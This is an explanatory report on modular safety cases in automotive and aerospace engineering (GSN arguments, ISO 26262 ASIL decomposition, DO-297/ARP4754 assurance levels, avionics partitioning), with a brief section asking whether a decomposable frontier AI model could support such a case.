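# Modular safety cases from automotive and aerospace engineering, and whether a decomposable frontier AI model could support one

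## What is a safety case, and why divide one into modules?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator, customer or independent assessor checks it for flaws. The practice became formal in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and spread after disasters such as the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers now write safety cases for aircraft, railways, cars, medical systems and high-rise buildings.

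A large system's safety case is often too big for one team to write or one reader to follow, so engineers split it into modules. Each module has its own claims, argument, evidence and context, and a declared interface to the other modules. Whether the split is valid depends on the system as much as on how the case is written. For example, an argument about the brakes can be made separately only if nothing else in the car can invalidate it without anyone noticing.

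### Hazards, requirements and two kinds of failure

A car's electric parking brake has a switch, a small computer, and a motor that clamps and releases the rear brakes. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the software vendor Ansys, defines the terms for what can go wrong that are used in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a brake that releases by itself. That hazard hurts nobody if the car is on level ground in a locked garage, so engineers pair it with an operational situation, such as the car being parked on a steep street with people below, and call the pair a hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

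The engineers use this analysis to derive safety requirements, which state what the system must or must never do to keep the risk tolerable. The main requirement for the parking brake might be that it shall not release unless the driver commands it. The engineers then derive more detailed requirements from this one and allocate each to an element, which is a part of the system made of hardware, software or both.

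Elements can fail randomly or systematically. A random hardware failure occurs unpredictably during the life of a part and follows a probability distribution. For example, a transistor in the motor circuit wears out and shorts, and the motor turns. Nobody can tell in which car this will happen, but the manufacturer can estimate the rate, commonly in failures per billion hours. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, production or maintenance, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. Suppose a programmer wrote the brake software so that, after a dip in battery voltage, the computer restarts and treats a meaningless signal from the switch as a command to release the brake. Every car with that software will release its brake after that kind of dip.

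A second transistor in series protects against one wearing out, because two parts seldom wear out at the same moment, but a second copy of the software gives no protection against a mistake in the first, because it contains the same mistake. Mistakes also have no wear-out rate to look up in a parts catalogue. The usual defence is stricter review, analysis and testing during development, and the car and aviation standards grade how much care each element needs. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) describes both kinds of failure as a growing risk as vehicles become more complex and carry more software.

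A car can also become dangerous when nothing in it has failed. Suppose one computer releases the brake whenever the engine pulls against it, so that drivers can move off smoothly, and another speeds up the engine to charge a weak battery. If someone leaves the car in gear, it can roll even though both computers are working as designed. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) raised this problem in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a comparison of six standards written for the US road safety agency. ISO 26262 defines a hazard in terms of malfunctioning behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from the design intent. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E includes any real or potential condition that could lead to death, injury or damage. Van Eikema Hommes warned that the ISO definition may leave out unsafe interactions between systems that all perform as intended.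 These are also the hazards that a divided safety case is most likely to miss, because they belong to no single part.

### The argument on paper

The UK Ministry of Defence has relied on safety cases for decades. Its current guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires a safety case to show, at a minimum, that the system meets its safety requirements, that those requirements come from a thorough analysis, and that they match the system as built. The last two matter because even perfect test results are weak evidence of safety if the requirements are wrong.

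*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001), a University of York report on which much later work on modules builds, divides a conventional safety case into four parts: the objectives (the safety requirements), the evidence (the results of study, analysis and test), the argument that connects the two, and the context in which the argument holds. Without the argument, readers would have to guess why the evidence is relevant.

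Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at York in the early 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains its current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Readers need to know only five symbols to follow most diagrams, and an argument with four claims about the parking brake uses all five.

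At the top stands a rectangle with the overall claim, which GSN users call a goal: "The parking brake does not release without a driver's command." A context symbol beside it fixes what the claim covers, say one particular car model on slopes of up to 20 percent. Under the goal comes a parallelogram, the strategy, which explains how the argument proceeds: "Argument over each identified cause of uncommanded release." Three more goals hang from it:

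- A short circuit in the motor drive cannot release the brake.
- The software orders a release only on a valid signal from the switch.
- The switch sends no release signal unless someone presses it.

Each of these ends in a circle, called a solution, which points to an item of evidence. For the short circuit, this might be a report of a test in which engineers shorted the drive on purpose; for the software, the results of code analysis and testing; and for the switch, its supplier's endurance trials. An oval marked with the letter A beside the strategy holds the assumption "These three are the only causes of uncommanded release." In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

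Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context and assumptions. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. Context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where the author attaches them. The 20 percent limit therefore applies to the switch supplier's evidence, even if the supplier doesn't know about the limit.

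The drawing as a whole represents the claim that if the three lower claims are true, the top one is too. SCSC says plainly that using GSN does not establish the truth of the argument. GSN is useful because it helps critics see which claims and assumptions to challenge. A critic who remembers the voltage dip will ask whether the software tests included one, and a critic who knows about the battery-charging function will challenge the assumption in the oval, which is false because that function is a fourth cause.

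### Why engineers divide the case

Safety cases are divided partly because different groups do the work. Kelly points out in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that British railway regulations of 2000 required separate safety cases from the companies that ran the track, the trains and the stations. A military aircraft may have separate cases for navigation, engine control and flight control. Suppliers have a harder problem, because a firm that sells an operating system for aircraft cannot write a safety case for it without knowing which aircraft will use it and what hazards that aircraft has. Some such firms sell a pack of raw evidence instead, which Kelly compares to selling a house buyer a heap of building materials. A module also supplies part of the argument. The supplier argues that the software has the properties any buyer is likely to need, for example that one program cannot write into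 another's memory, and lists what the buyer must take care of.

Once such a module exists, others can reuse it. The handbook of Railtrack, which then owned Britain's rail network, described a safety case for a points machine (the device that moves the rails at a junction), a second for using that machine in one type of junction, and a third for a particular re-signalling scheme. The second case relied on the first, and the third relied on the second. But Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, say a module can be reused only in a compatible context. They warn that judging compatibility is often complex and that a module general enough for several uses costs more to write and maintain.

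Fenn and colleagues, who wrote for a consortium of British avionics companies, were mainly concerned with the cost of change. The consortium's analysis found that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of recertifying an aircraft system depended on the size and complexity of the system and hardly at all on the size of the change. For many changes, recertification cost nearly as much as the original certification, or more. Costs are this high when engineers can't show which parts of a safety argument a change leaves unaffected, because they then have to re-examine all of it. The consortium wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

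The consortium tested the idea by writing a modular safety case for the software of a military aircraft's mission computer, alongside the conventional case the project was already producing. The trial showed that a modular case was feasible for that kind of computer, whose architecture was already modular. The consortium did not measure the saving, because the method for re-certifying changes piece by piece was still under development. Fenn and colleagues also expected that the extra analysis at the start would not be worthwhile for a small system or one that nobody plans to change.

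Dividing a safety case also creates risks. Safety, as Kelly puts it, is not a "sum of parts" property. Two teams may each assume the other is handling a hazard, so neither does. One neglected module can undermine several careful ones that depend on it. Each team may also argue well about its own subsystem while nobody addresses how the subsystems interact, which is how the car on the hill comes to roll. Fenn and colleagues found that modules about physical parts of a system often claim only that the part has certain guaranteed properties, and make no claim about safety. A safety argument appears once someone joins the modules together.

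### Three uses of division

Engineers can mean any of three things by "dividing" a safety argument, and evidence that justifies one may be useless for justifying another.

Engineers may share one requirement between redundant elements. In the parking brake, the main computer could refuse to release without a command, while a separate monitoring chip cuts power to the motor if it starts to turn without one. Either alone would keep the car in place. ISO 26262 calls this ASIL decomposition. An ASIL, or Automotive Safety Integrity Level, grades how strict the development must be. Each element may carry a lower grade than a single element would, provided the two are sufficiently independent. If the same voltage dip could make both the computer and the monitor malfunction, the car could be left with no protection against an uncommanded release.

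Or they may let elements developed with different rigour coexist. The brake software might run on the same processor as the code for the seat-belt chime. The chime does nothing to hold the car, and no manufacturer wants to pay to develop it as strictly as the brake. The case then needs evidence that faulty chime code cannot overwrite the brake software's memory or take up its processor time. A voltage dip that upsets both at once adds no new problem, because the argument for the brake never relied on the chime. For large software systems with subsystems of differing integrity, British defence guidance that Kelly quotes proposes a case for each subsystem and one above them to justify the combination.

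The last use of modules is to keep part of an argument after a change. Suppose the manufacturer switches to another supplier's brake motor. Its engineers can write a new module for the motor and keep those for the switch and the software if every assumption those modules contain about the old motor, such as its current draw or speed, was written down and is also true of the new one. The elements can be closely linked, as long as the links are recorded and the change leaves them intact. A module can also become invalid when no element has changed, for instance when the company starts selling the car in a city with steeper streets.

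Partitioning the processor's memory helps the brake and chime software run on the same processor. It is not evidence that the computer and the monitor are free of a shared design mistake, and it does not show which claims still hold with a new motor.

### Why the question arises for AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have drafted templates, according to Feakins and colleagues. They object that most of this work argues from tests around deployment and neglects the decisions made during development. They also cite a proposal to inform safety cases with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the computations inside a neural network do. Some researchers hope to go further and argue about a model part by part. If a dangerous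 ability sat in an identifiable part of the network, a developer might remove that part, write a module arguing that the ability is gone, and keep the rest of the argument. This would require a decomposable model, one whose behaviour people can explain, change or remove part by part, with small and known effects on the rest. The safety case would also have to deal mostly with systematic failures, since every copy of a model carries whatever flaws its training left in it.

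Car and aircraft engineers need more than a diagram with boxes in it before they accept a division of a system. Fenn and colleagues would have them ask whether they can make a stand-alone argument about each piece, isolate the interactions and argue about those, and show that the pieces do not interfere, all to the level of assurance that the system demands. Can evidence about the parts of a large language model pass the same test, whether the parts were found in a trained network or built into it on purpose?

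## How does ISO 26262 share one safety requirement between two elements?

ISO 26262 grades requirements, and each element takes the grade of the strictest requirement that engineers allocate to it. Changing the allocation can therefore change how strictly a team has to develop each element. ASIL decomposition uses this by allocating the same requirement to two elements.

### From a hazardous event to an ASIL

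Engineers score each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces the grid that turns the scores into an ASIL:

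| Severity and controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 with C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 with C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1 with C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 with C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S2 with C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 with C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 with C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3 with C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 with C3 | A | B | C | D |

QM means that ordinary quality management is enough. An event that scores zero on any scale needs no ASIL. For all other events, adding the three scores gives the same result as the grid: a total of 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

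A parking brake that releases by itself on a steep street might score S3 for severity, and C3 for controllability because nobody is in the driver's seat. The ASIL then depends on exposure. It is D if cars are often parked on steep streets, and drops to C, B and then A as the situation becomes rarer.

So a hazard with a low ASIL can still cause a severe accident. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. They listed 48 driving situations, varying speed, road type, manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians, and gave each hazard the highest ASIL it received in any of them. The ASIL also depends on which other systems the engineers assume are working. An unintended sideways movement may receive a lower ASIL if it is caused by a brake fault than by a steering fault,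 because the driver can still steer when the fault is in the brakes.

The rating depends just as much on the driver's attention. The five hazards of the lane-centering system ranged from ASIL B to ASIL D with an attentive driver, but all five were ASIL D when Becker and colleagues assumed that the driver might not be paying attention.

The ASIL then passes to a safety goal, the top-level requirement that addresses the hazard. *Safety Use Case Example* (2025), from AUTOSAR, a partnership of car companies that standardises vehicle software, uses the loss of both low-beam headlights. The worst case is a winding, unlit country road, and the hazard is rated ASIL B. The safety goal is to prevent total loss of the low beam. The safe state, which is the condition the system must fall back to, is lights on, and the system must reach it within 500 milliseconds.

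### The permitted splits and their conditions

An element that could violate a safety goal by failing alone inherits the goal's ASIL in full. Where two elements would both have to fail, engineers may choose from a short list of splits, which the documentation of the modelling-tool vendor No Magic sets out:

| Original ASIL | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
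| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter outside the bracket is the ASIL to which the team develops the element, and the letter inside is the requirement's ASIL before it was first split. An element marked B(D) is therefore developed to ASIL B as one of two elements sharing a requirement that began as ASIL D. The letter inside the bracket stays the same through further splits, so B(D) can become A(D) + A(D), and four elements at A(D) can end up sharing one ASIL D requirement.

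Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, treat the table as arithmetic. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two halves of every split add up to the original. This makes the table easy to remember, but it is no reason to believe that two elements developed to B are as trustworthy as one developed to D. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis*, a 2009 conference paper, complained that standards had until then presented such ideas "without any justification". Any justification for the splits has to come from the conditions.

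ASIL decomposition has two conditions. Each of the new requirements must satisfy the original by itself, and the engineers must allocate them to sufficiently independent elements. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that both requirements keep the original ASIL if the elements are not independent enough. In the parking brake, the computer must hold the car however the monitoring chip fails, and the chip must hold it however the computer fails. If one voltage dip can disrupt both, both requirements stay at ASIL D. The second element may still make the car safer, but the manufacturer must then develop two elements to ASIL D instead of one.

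Even a valid decomposition does not change the targets for random hardware failures. ISO 26262 calls these targets hardware metrics and sets them according to the ASIL of the safety goal. *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) lists the belief that decomposition relaxes them among ten misconceptions. Two elements at B(D) still have to meet the hardware targets for D. Decomposition instead reduces the work required to prevent systematic failures, such as those caused by design mistakes. This is odd, because design mistakes are what two elements are most likely to share, and it is why decomposition depends so much on the elements being independent.

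Two elements can also be redundant for one hazard and not for another. Azevedo and colleagues analysed an electric car in which each wheel has both a friction brake and a motor that can slow it. They considered two hazards at a single wheel. The first was no braking when the driver asks for it, which they rated ASIL D for illustration. The second was too much or too little braking, which they rated ASIL A.

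Their software listed the smallest combinations of failures that would cause each hazard. For the loss of braking it found 19 combinations, 18 of which needed two failures and one of which was a single failure. For the wrong amount of braking it found 11, and 10 of those were single failures, because either device can cause this hazard on its own. The two devices could therefore share the requirement to brake at all, but hardly any of the requirement to brake by the right amount. A component involved in both hazards has to satisfy the constraints from both. Even this one-wheel model had 125 possible allocations of ASILs.

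The rules are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), which is still the current edition. It has separate clauses for decomposition, the coexistence of elements and the analysis of dependent failures. ISO's list of the main changes since 2011 includes additional guidance on dependent failures and updated hardware targets but nothing on decomposition, so older explanations of how requirements are split are still usable.

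ISO is revising the standard. Work on a new Part 9 began in October 2024, and the comment period on its second working draft closed in March 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, is further along, and a draft went out for a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted the third edition would appear in 2027.

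### A motor that must not start at speed

Favaro and Piovesan's main example shows how engineers work out how to split a requirement, including a couple of attempts that don't work. They presented it in Milan in February 2011, nine months before ISO (2011) published the first edition of the standard, so they had only drafts to work from. Their treatment agrees with the conditions above.

Several sensors feed a microprocessor. Its software uses their readings to decide whether to run a motor, and sends a command to a driver circuit, which powers the motor. The safety goal, rated ASIL D, is to avoid undesired activation of the motor, and the safe state is motor off. Each sensor measures something different, and a fault in any one could start the motor, so they all inherit ASIL D. Everything else in the chain initially inherits it too.

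The first reduction involves no decomposition. The motor is a brushless three-phase type, which turns only when it receives three precisely timed signals, and a broken driver circuit could not produce those by accident. Favaro and Piovesan therefore lower the driver circuit, its command line and the motor itself to QM. They could not have done so with a motor that runs on a steady current. (They remark that many engineers don't know an ASIL can come down in this way, simply because someone has looked closely at the technology.)

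Next they return to the hazard analysis and suppose that undesired activation is dangerous only above a certain speed. This lets them add a safety mechanism, which uses a speed sensor and supporting hardware and software to prevent activation above that threshold. The original function can now hurt someone only if it fails while the car is moving fast and the speed check fails too.

Adding a safety mechanism does not by itself lower any ASIL, because the engineers still have to choose how to split the requirement and show that the split meets the conditions.

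Favaro and Piovesan try splitting the software first, since they would rather not pay for more hardware. Everything that could violate the safety goal, including the operating system and the speed check, stays at D(D), and the rest of the application software and firmware drops to QM. But all this code runs on one processor, and they raise concerns about the operating system, firmware, memory and arithmetic unit that the two groups share. A stray write from the QM code might change the speed threshold, or a fault in the arithmetic unit might corrupt both calculations. The split is acceptable only if the engineers can establish independence in the hardware as well as the software, and the hardware metrics would stay at D regardless. Favaro and Piovesan decide that there are too many issues and abandon the idea.

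The proposed solution moves the speed check off the processor and into a separate "safety element", which reads the speed and disables the driver circuit above the threshold, whatever the processor commands. The safety element can be a programmable gate array, a chip that engineers configure once to act as a simple state machine. It has no operating system, has its own clock and power supply, and costs about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. The safety element is assigned D(D), and the main processor drops to QM along with its operating system and application software. Stray writes and clock stalls on the processor can no longer disrupt the speed check.

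This removes the doubts about the shared processor, but the argument still depends on the finding that activation is harmless at low speed. If that finding is wrong, the safety element will allow a dangerous activation while working as designed, and only QM software will be left to prevent it.

Favaro and Piovesan also consider the other two splits of D. B(D) + B(D) would take two roughly equal processors running deliberately different software, which they call prohibitively expensive. C(D) + A(D) is possible, and most engineers would want to give the C to the simple safety element and the A to the complicated processor. Their project had to do the reverse. The safety element was a legacy part they had to use, and it may have been too simple to meet anything stricter than A.

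Azevedo and colleagues' cost scale gives a different ranking. They assign 10 units to A, 20 to B, 40 to C and 50 to D, partly on anecdotal evidence that the biggest jump is from B to C. On that scale, B(D) + B(D) is the cheapest way to split a D, at 40 units against 50 for either alternative. But the scale covers only the grades, and leaves out the second processor and second team of programmers that made the option too expensive for Favaro and Piovesan. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is not ideal for real projects, and that designers must also weigh legacy components and the difficulty of proving independence.

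### A split that fits the table and fails

*The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262* (Ward and Crozier, 2012) argues that "requirements decomposition" would be a better name for ASIL decomposition, and shows what goes wrong when engineers forget that they are decomposing a requirement. The current name suggests that they are dividing the grade, and the table can tempt them to start from the grade they would like and then look for two elements on the diagram to assign it to.

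FS Micro's *Article #302* describes a car with four-wheel steer-by-wire, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Sensors read the driver's input, and an electronic control unit (ECU) turns it into commands for two actuators, one on the front axle and one on the rear. One requirement, rated ASIL D, is that a failure of these actuators must not leave the vehicle without directional control.

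In the faulty split, the front actuator shall provide directional control according to the ECU's commands, at C(D), and the rear actuator shall do the same, at A(D). The split looks valid because C(D) + A(D) is permitted, the actuators are physically separate, and the wording sounds like a safety requirement.

But if the front wheels jam at full left lock, the driver can't steer the car even if the rear actuator follows every command perfectly, so the second requirement does not satisfy the original by itself. *Article #303* (sakurai, 2020), a commentary on the paper, adds that both actuators take their commands from the same ECU, so they are not independent and the split fails both conditions.

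sakurai's diagnosis is that the engineers have decomposed the elements instead of the requirement. The original says what must not happen to the vehicle when something fails. The two replacements describe the ordinary job of two components. A valid pair would each have to guarantee directional control in spite of a failure on the other side. For example, the front axle might have two motors, each strong enough to steer alone and each designed to let go when it fails, with separate control electronics.

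Another ASIL D requirement on the same steering system suits decomposition better. A failure of the steering-wheel sensing must not give the ECU incorrect information about the driver's intended direction. Ward and Crozier use three redundant sensors and decompose the requirement in two stages. If no sensor may drop to QM, every two-stage split the table allows ends with one sensor at B(D) and two at A(D).

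A related mistake is to treat the split as a calculation of failure rates. sakurai points out that people often multiply two failure rates per hour and read the product as a new rate, although its unit is "per hour squared". The calculation also needs a length of time. Favaro and Piovesan object more generally that decomposition mainly addresses systematic problems, such as a poor architecture, which may have no failure rate to multiply.

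They also correct some practical misconceptions. ISO 26262 does not require decomposition. Decomposing software is often harder and more expensive than decomposing hardware, because diversity and independence are so difficult to achieve. In a modern microcontroller that runs many functions with different ASILs, decomposition may be practically impossible.

### Elements of different ASIL on one computer

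Most of the code in a car's control unit may have nothing to do with safety, and engineers may only need to keep it from disturbing the code that does. ISO 26262 has a separate rule for this. Elements with different ASILs, or with none, may coexist if the engineers can show freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in a less strictly developed element cannot cascade into a more strictly developed one and violate its safety requirement. Otherwise they must develop all the elements to the highest ASIL present.

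The brake and the seat-belt chime do not share a safety requirement, so nobody has to show that no single event could disable both. Favaro and Piovesan's abandoned software split is close to this situation. They assigned QM to code that they assumed could not violate the safety goal. If that code had no share of the safety requirement, the coexistence rule would have required them to show freedom from interference, which is a weaker claim than full independence but would still not have been easy to show on their shared processor.

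ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, describes the two designs that follow from the rule. In a "maximum ASIL" design, the team develops all the software in a control unit to the highest ASIL that any of it needs. This suits a unit in which most of the code is safety-related, and the team doesn't have to keep parts of the software separate. However, code that didn't need the highest ASIL costs more to develop, and bought-in software is hard to use because the buyer often can't find out how the supplier developed it. Software developed to a strict standard can also still contain errors, and nothing in this design stops an error in one function from spreading to another.

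A "mixed ASIL" design keeps elements with different grades separate. ZVEI warns that without further measures, the whole system has only the integrity of its weakest element. Engineers must either prevent interference through memory, timing and communication, or detect it and bring the system to a safe state in time. A faulty program can overwrite another's data, occupy the processor so long that the other runs too late, or corrupt a message in transit.

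A control unit can detect an accidental memory overwrite after it happens by storing each safety-related value twice, the second time with every bit inverted, and comparing the two copies whenever it reads them. A memory protection unit, a hardware feature of the processor, blocks the write before it happens. ZVEI describes the hardware protection as typically necessary for ASIL C and D, and the lighter checks as sufficient for typical projects at ASIL A or B.

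Separating the elements slows the software down because it has to switch between protected areas. In older code, safety-related and other functions are often so entangled that engineers have to redesign the architecture before they can separate anything. The mechanism that keeps the elements apart must also meet the highest ASIL of the functions it protects. If the brake is at ASIL D, the chime can stay at QM, but the mechanism that stops the chime from writing into the brake's memory must meet ASIL D.

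## How does aviation certify functions that share a computer?

Aircraft makers face the same problem as with the brake and the seat-belt chime, but on a larger scale, because one computer may run software for several functions of very different importance. To certify the computer, engineers need to know how strictly to develop each function and need evidence that the functions cannot interfere with one another.

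### Levels and functional failure sets

The strictness depends on a development assurance level. ARP4754A, a guideline that the engineering society SAE International published in 2010, sets the rules for assigning it. The levels run from A, the strictest, to E, the least strict, which is the reverse of the car industry's lettering.

Engineers first list the ways each aircraft function could go wrong, which the guideline calls failure conditions, and classify each by its worst effect. In *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues show which level each class requires: A for a catastrophic failure condition, B for a hazardous one, C for a major one, D for a minor one, and E for one with no safety effect. The level depends only on severity, whereas an ASIL also depends on exposure and controllability.

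The level concerns mistakes in development. Random failures have separate probability targets, and people often confuse the two. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), from a consultation by the European aviation regulator, includes one respondent's complaint that some organisations try to convert levels into probabilities, which the respondent called "theoretically and practically incorrect".

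ARP4754A gives credit for redundancy through functional failure sets. Beland (2008) presented the draft rules in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* at a conference of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. A functional failure set is a single member, or a specific group of members, whose anomalous behaviour leads to a failure condition, whether through random failure or systematic error. A member can be a function, part of a function, or an item (a piece of hardware or software), and the members of a set can belong to different systems. Each set contains only the failures needed to cause the condition, so it is the same kind of list that Azevedo and colleagues' software produced for the electric car's wheel.

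Suppose an airliner can stop on a short runway with either its wheel brakes or its thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, and that losing both would be catastrophic. The brakes and the reversers then form one functional failure set. Beland's table gives the permitted levels:

| Failure condition | One member, or members that are not independent | Independent members, option 1 | Independent members, option 2 |
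|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the others at C or stricter | Two at B, the others at C or stricter |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the others at D or stricter | Two at C, the others at D or stricter |
| Major | C | One at C, the others according to their own effects | Two at D, the others according to their own effects |

Engineers may therefore develop the brakes to level A and the reversers to level C, or both to level B. If the set had a third member, they could use A, C and C, or B, B and C.

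Every member must also meet the level required for the worst effect it could cause alone. If a reverser deploying in flight could cause a catastrophe by itself, its controls also form a set with only one member, and they need level A however good the brakes are.

Even when both members are developed to level B, Beland stresses that engineers must still develop and integrate the overall function to level A. They also may not apply the table repeatedly to reach lower levels. Beland jokingly calls this "DALgebra", in which A equals B and B, and B equals either B and D or C and C, so B, D, C and C should make an A. The guideline prevents this by requiring engineers to stay in the table row where they started. However finely they divide a function whose failure is catastrophic, they need at least one member at A or two at B, and none below C.

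The car rules are looser than aviation's. ISO 26262 allows a drop from ASIL D to QM, and repeated splits down to four elements at A(D). Aviation allows a drop of at most two levels, which Sorokos and colleagues attribute to the severity of aircraft hazards. If the strictest level in each scheme counts as 4, the two halves of a split ASIL D add up to 4, while aviation's pairs, A with C or B with B, add up to 6. Both schemes allow these reductions only for independent elements.

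In December 2023, SAE International replaced ARP4754A with *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). The new revision keeps the general principles of level assignment but moves the detailed procedure into a companion guideline, SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). It refers readers to that companion for safety assessment and to DO-297 for computers that several functions share. SAE International published further explanation in June 2026 in its *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026).

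### Independent functions and independent items

ARP4754A distinguishes functional independence from item development independence. Two functions are functionally independent if their requirements differ, so that one mistaken or misread requirement cannot affect both. Two items have item development independence if their designs differ, so that a shared coding mistake, hardware design mistake or faulty development tool cannot affect both.

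Engineers can have either kind without the other. Wheel brakes and thrust reversers have different jobs and requirements, but if both control programs run under the same operating system on the same model of computer, one mistake in that operating system could disable both, so the shared items must meet level A. In the reverse case, two teams might write different programs from one brake specification. If the specification contains the wrong speed threshold, both programs will use it. The items may still take lower levels from the table, but the function and its requirements need level A. Beland adds that the rules are not meant to endorse n-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program.

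With both kinds of independence, engineers can use the table once for functions and once for items, staying in the same row, but they have to check how the function and item levels combine. Suppose they assign level A to the brake function and C to the reverser function, then C to the brake software and A to the reverser software. The two functions obey the rule, and so do the two pieces of software, but a mistake in the brake software could coincide with a mistake in the reverser's requirements, and the engineers developed both only to level C. Beland tells engineers to look for such cross-combinations and reassign the levels if they find one.

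### From one computer per function to a shared computer

Traditional airliners have a federated architecture, in which each major function, such as the autopilot or flight management, has its own computer. Faults seldom spread from one function to another because the functions share little except some data.

The computer scientist John Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for NASA and the FAA, describes the drawbacks of dedicating each processor to one function. The major functions of a large airliner may use as many as 50 processors, which add weight and need power, cooling and maintenance. They provide surprisingly little spare capacity because one function's processors can't be used for another, and a single faulty processor may prevent takeoff.

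Rushby argues that the separation also reduces safety. The autothrottle manages engine thrust and the autopilot manages pitch angle, but changing thrust or pitch affects the other, and no higher function coordinated the two systems. In turbulence, they could keep disrupting each other's control. Manufacturers added special modes to handle such problems, and the growing number of modes confused pilots. Rushby attributes some of the interface problems behind numerous fatal crashes to this artificial separation.

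In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions share a fault-tolerant computer system. *Generating and Maintaining a Safety Argument for Integrated Modular Systems*, by Nicholson, Conmy and colleagues, describes a version that follows ARINC 653, an avionics software standard. Cabinets around the aircraft hold computing modules, and a network connects the modules to one another and to sensors and actuators. Each module contains one or more partitions. A partition is an area of memory that belongs to one application, or part of one, and has its own share of processor time. The module runs its partitions in a repeating cycle.

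When the autothrottle and autopilot ran on separate computers, a faulty autothrottle could not write into the autopilot's memory because no wire led there. A shared module has no such physical barrier, so designers must replace it with hardware and software mechanisms, an approach called partitioning.

### How one function can disturb another

Interference on a shared computer can take four main routes:

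- **Hardware resources.** Programs share processor time, memory and the communication bus. A program stuck in a loop may use up the time that another needs, and a computer that transmits out of turn may block the bus.
- **Control coupling.** One program can alter what another does or when it does it, for example by sending commands to its actuators or by keeping it waiting for a reply.
- **Data coupling.** A program can overwrite another's data or code, or pass it wrong values. Rushby cites the Phobos I spacecraft, which was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.
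- **Hardware failure.** A fault in shared hardware can affect every program that uses it. The protection hardware is a particular worry, because one flipped bit in its address tables may repeatedly direct one program's writes into another program's memory.

Spatial partitioning protects memory and private devices. It usually relies on a memory management unit, which checks each memory access against tables that only the kernel, the core of the operating system, may change. Temporal partitioning uses schedules and timeouts to protect each program's access to the processor and other shared resources, including how promptly it gets them. Neither protects a function against the failure of its own processor, so designers run copies of the function on several processors, as they would in a federated aircraft.

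When several computers share a bus, a device called a guardian stops each computer from transmitting outside its time slot. In *Partitioning and Protection*, a set of slides for an FAA session, Rushby specifies that the guardian must fail independently of the transmitter it controls. Otherwise, the fault that makes a computer transmit at the wrong time might also disable the guardian.

Rushby proposes a "gold standard" for partitioning, which is that it should contain faults as effectively as an idealised system in which every partition has its own processor and every message between partitions has its own wire. This is a useful way to think about the problem, but engineers can't test software on the idealised system because it doesn't exist. Engineers at the avionics company Collins suggested instead that software in one partition must have no effect on the behaviour or performance of software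 in another. If that is true, a supplier can test a program on the real computer while the other partitions are empty, and the results will still apply when other companies' programs fill them.

The alternative standard works without changes only for isolated functions. An autopilot that receives airspeed data from another program should respond to that data, so engineers have to permit the intended effects and exclude all others.

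Partitioning can also reduce the work needed after a change. Nicholson and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of change to an IMA system, ranging from an edit that affects a single partition to a new operating system. If the edit changes no outside function or resource dependency, engineers may be able to keep most of the existing safety argument. This works better when designers have left spare memory and processor time in each partition, because a program can then grow without changing the partition boundaries. A new operating system can affect the argument for everything that runs on it.

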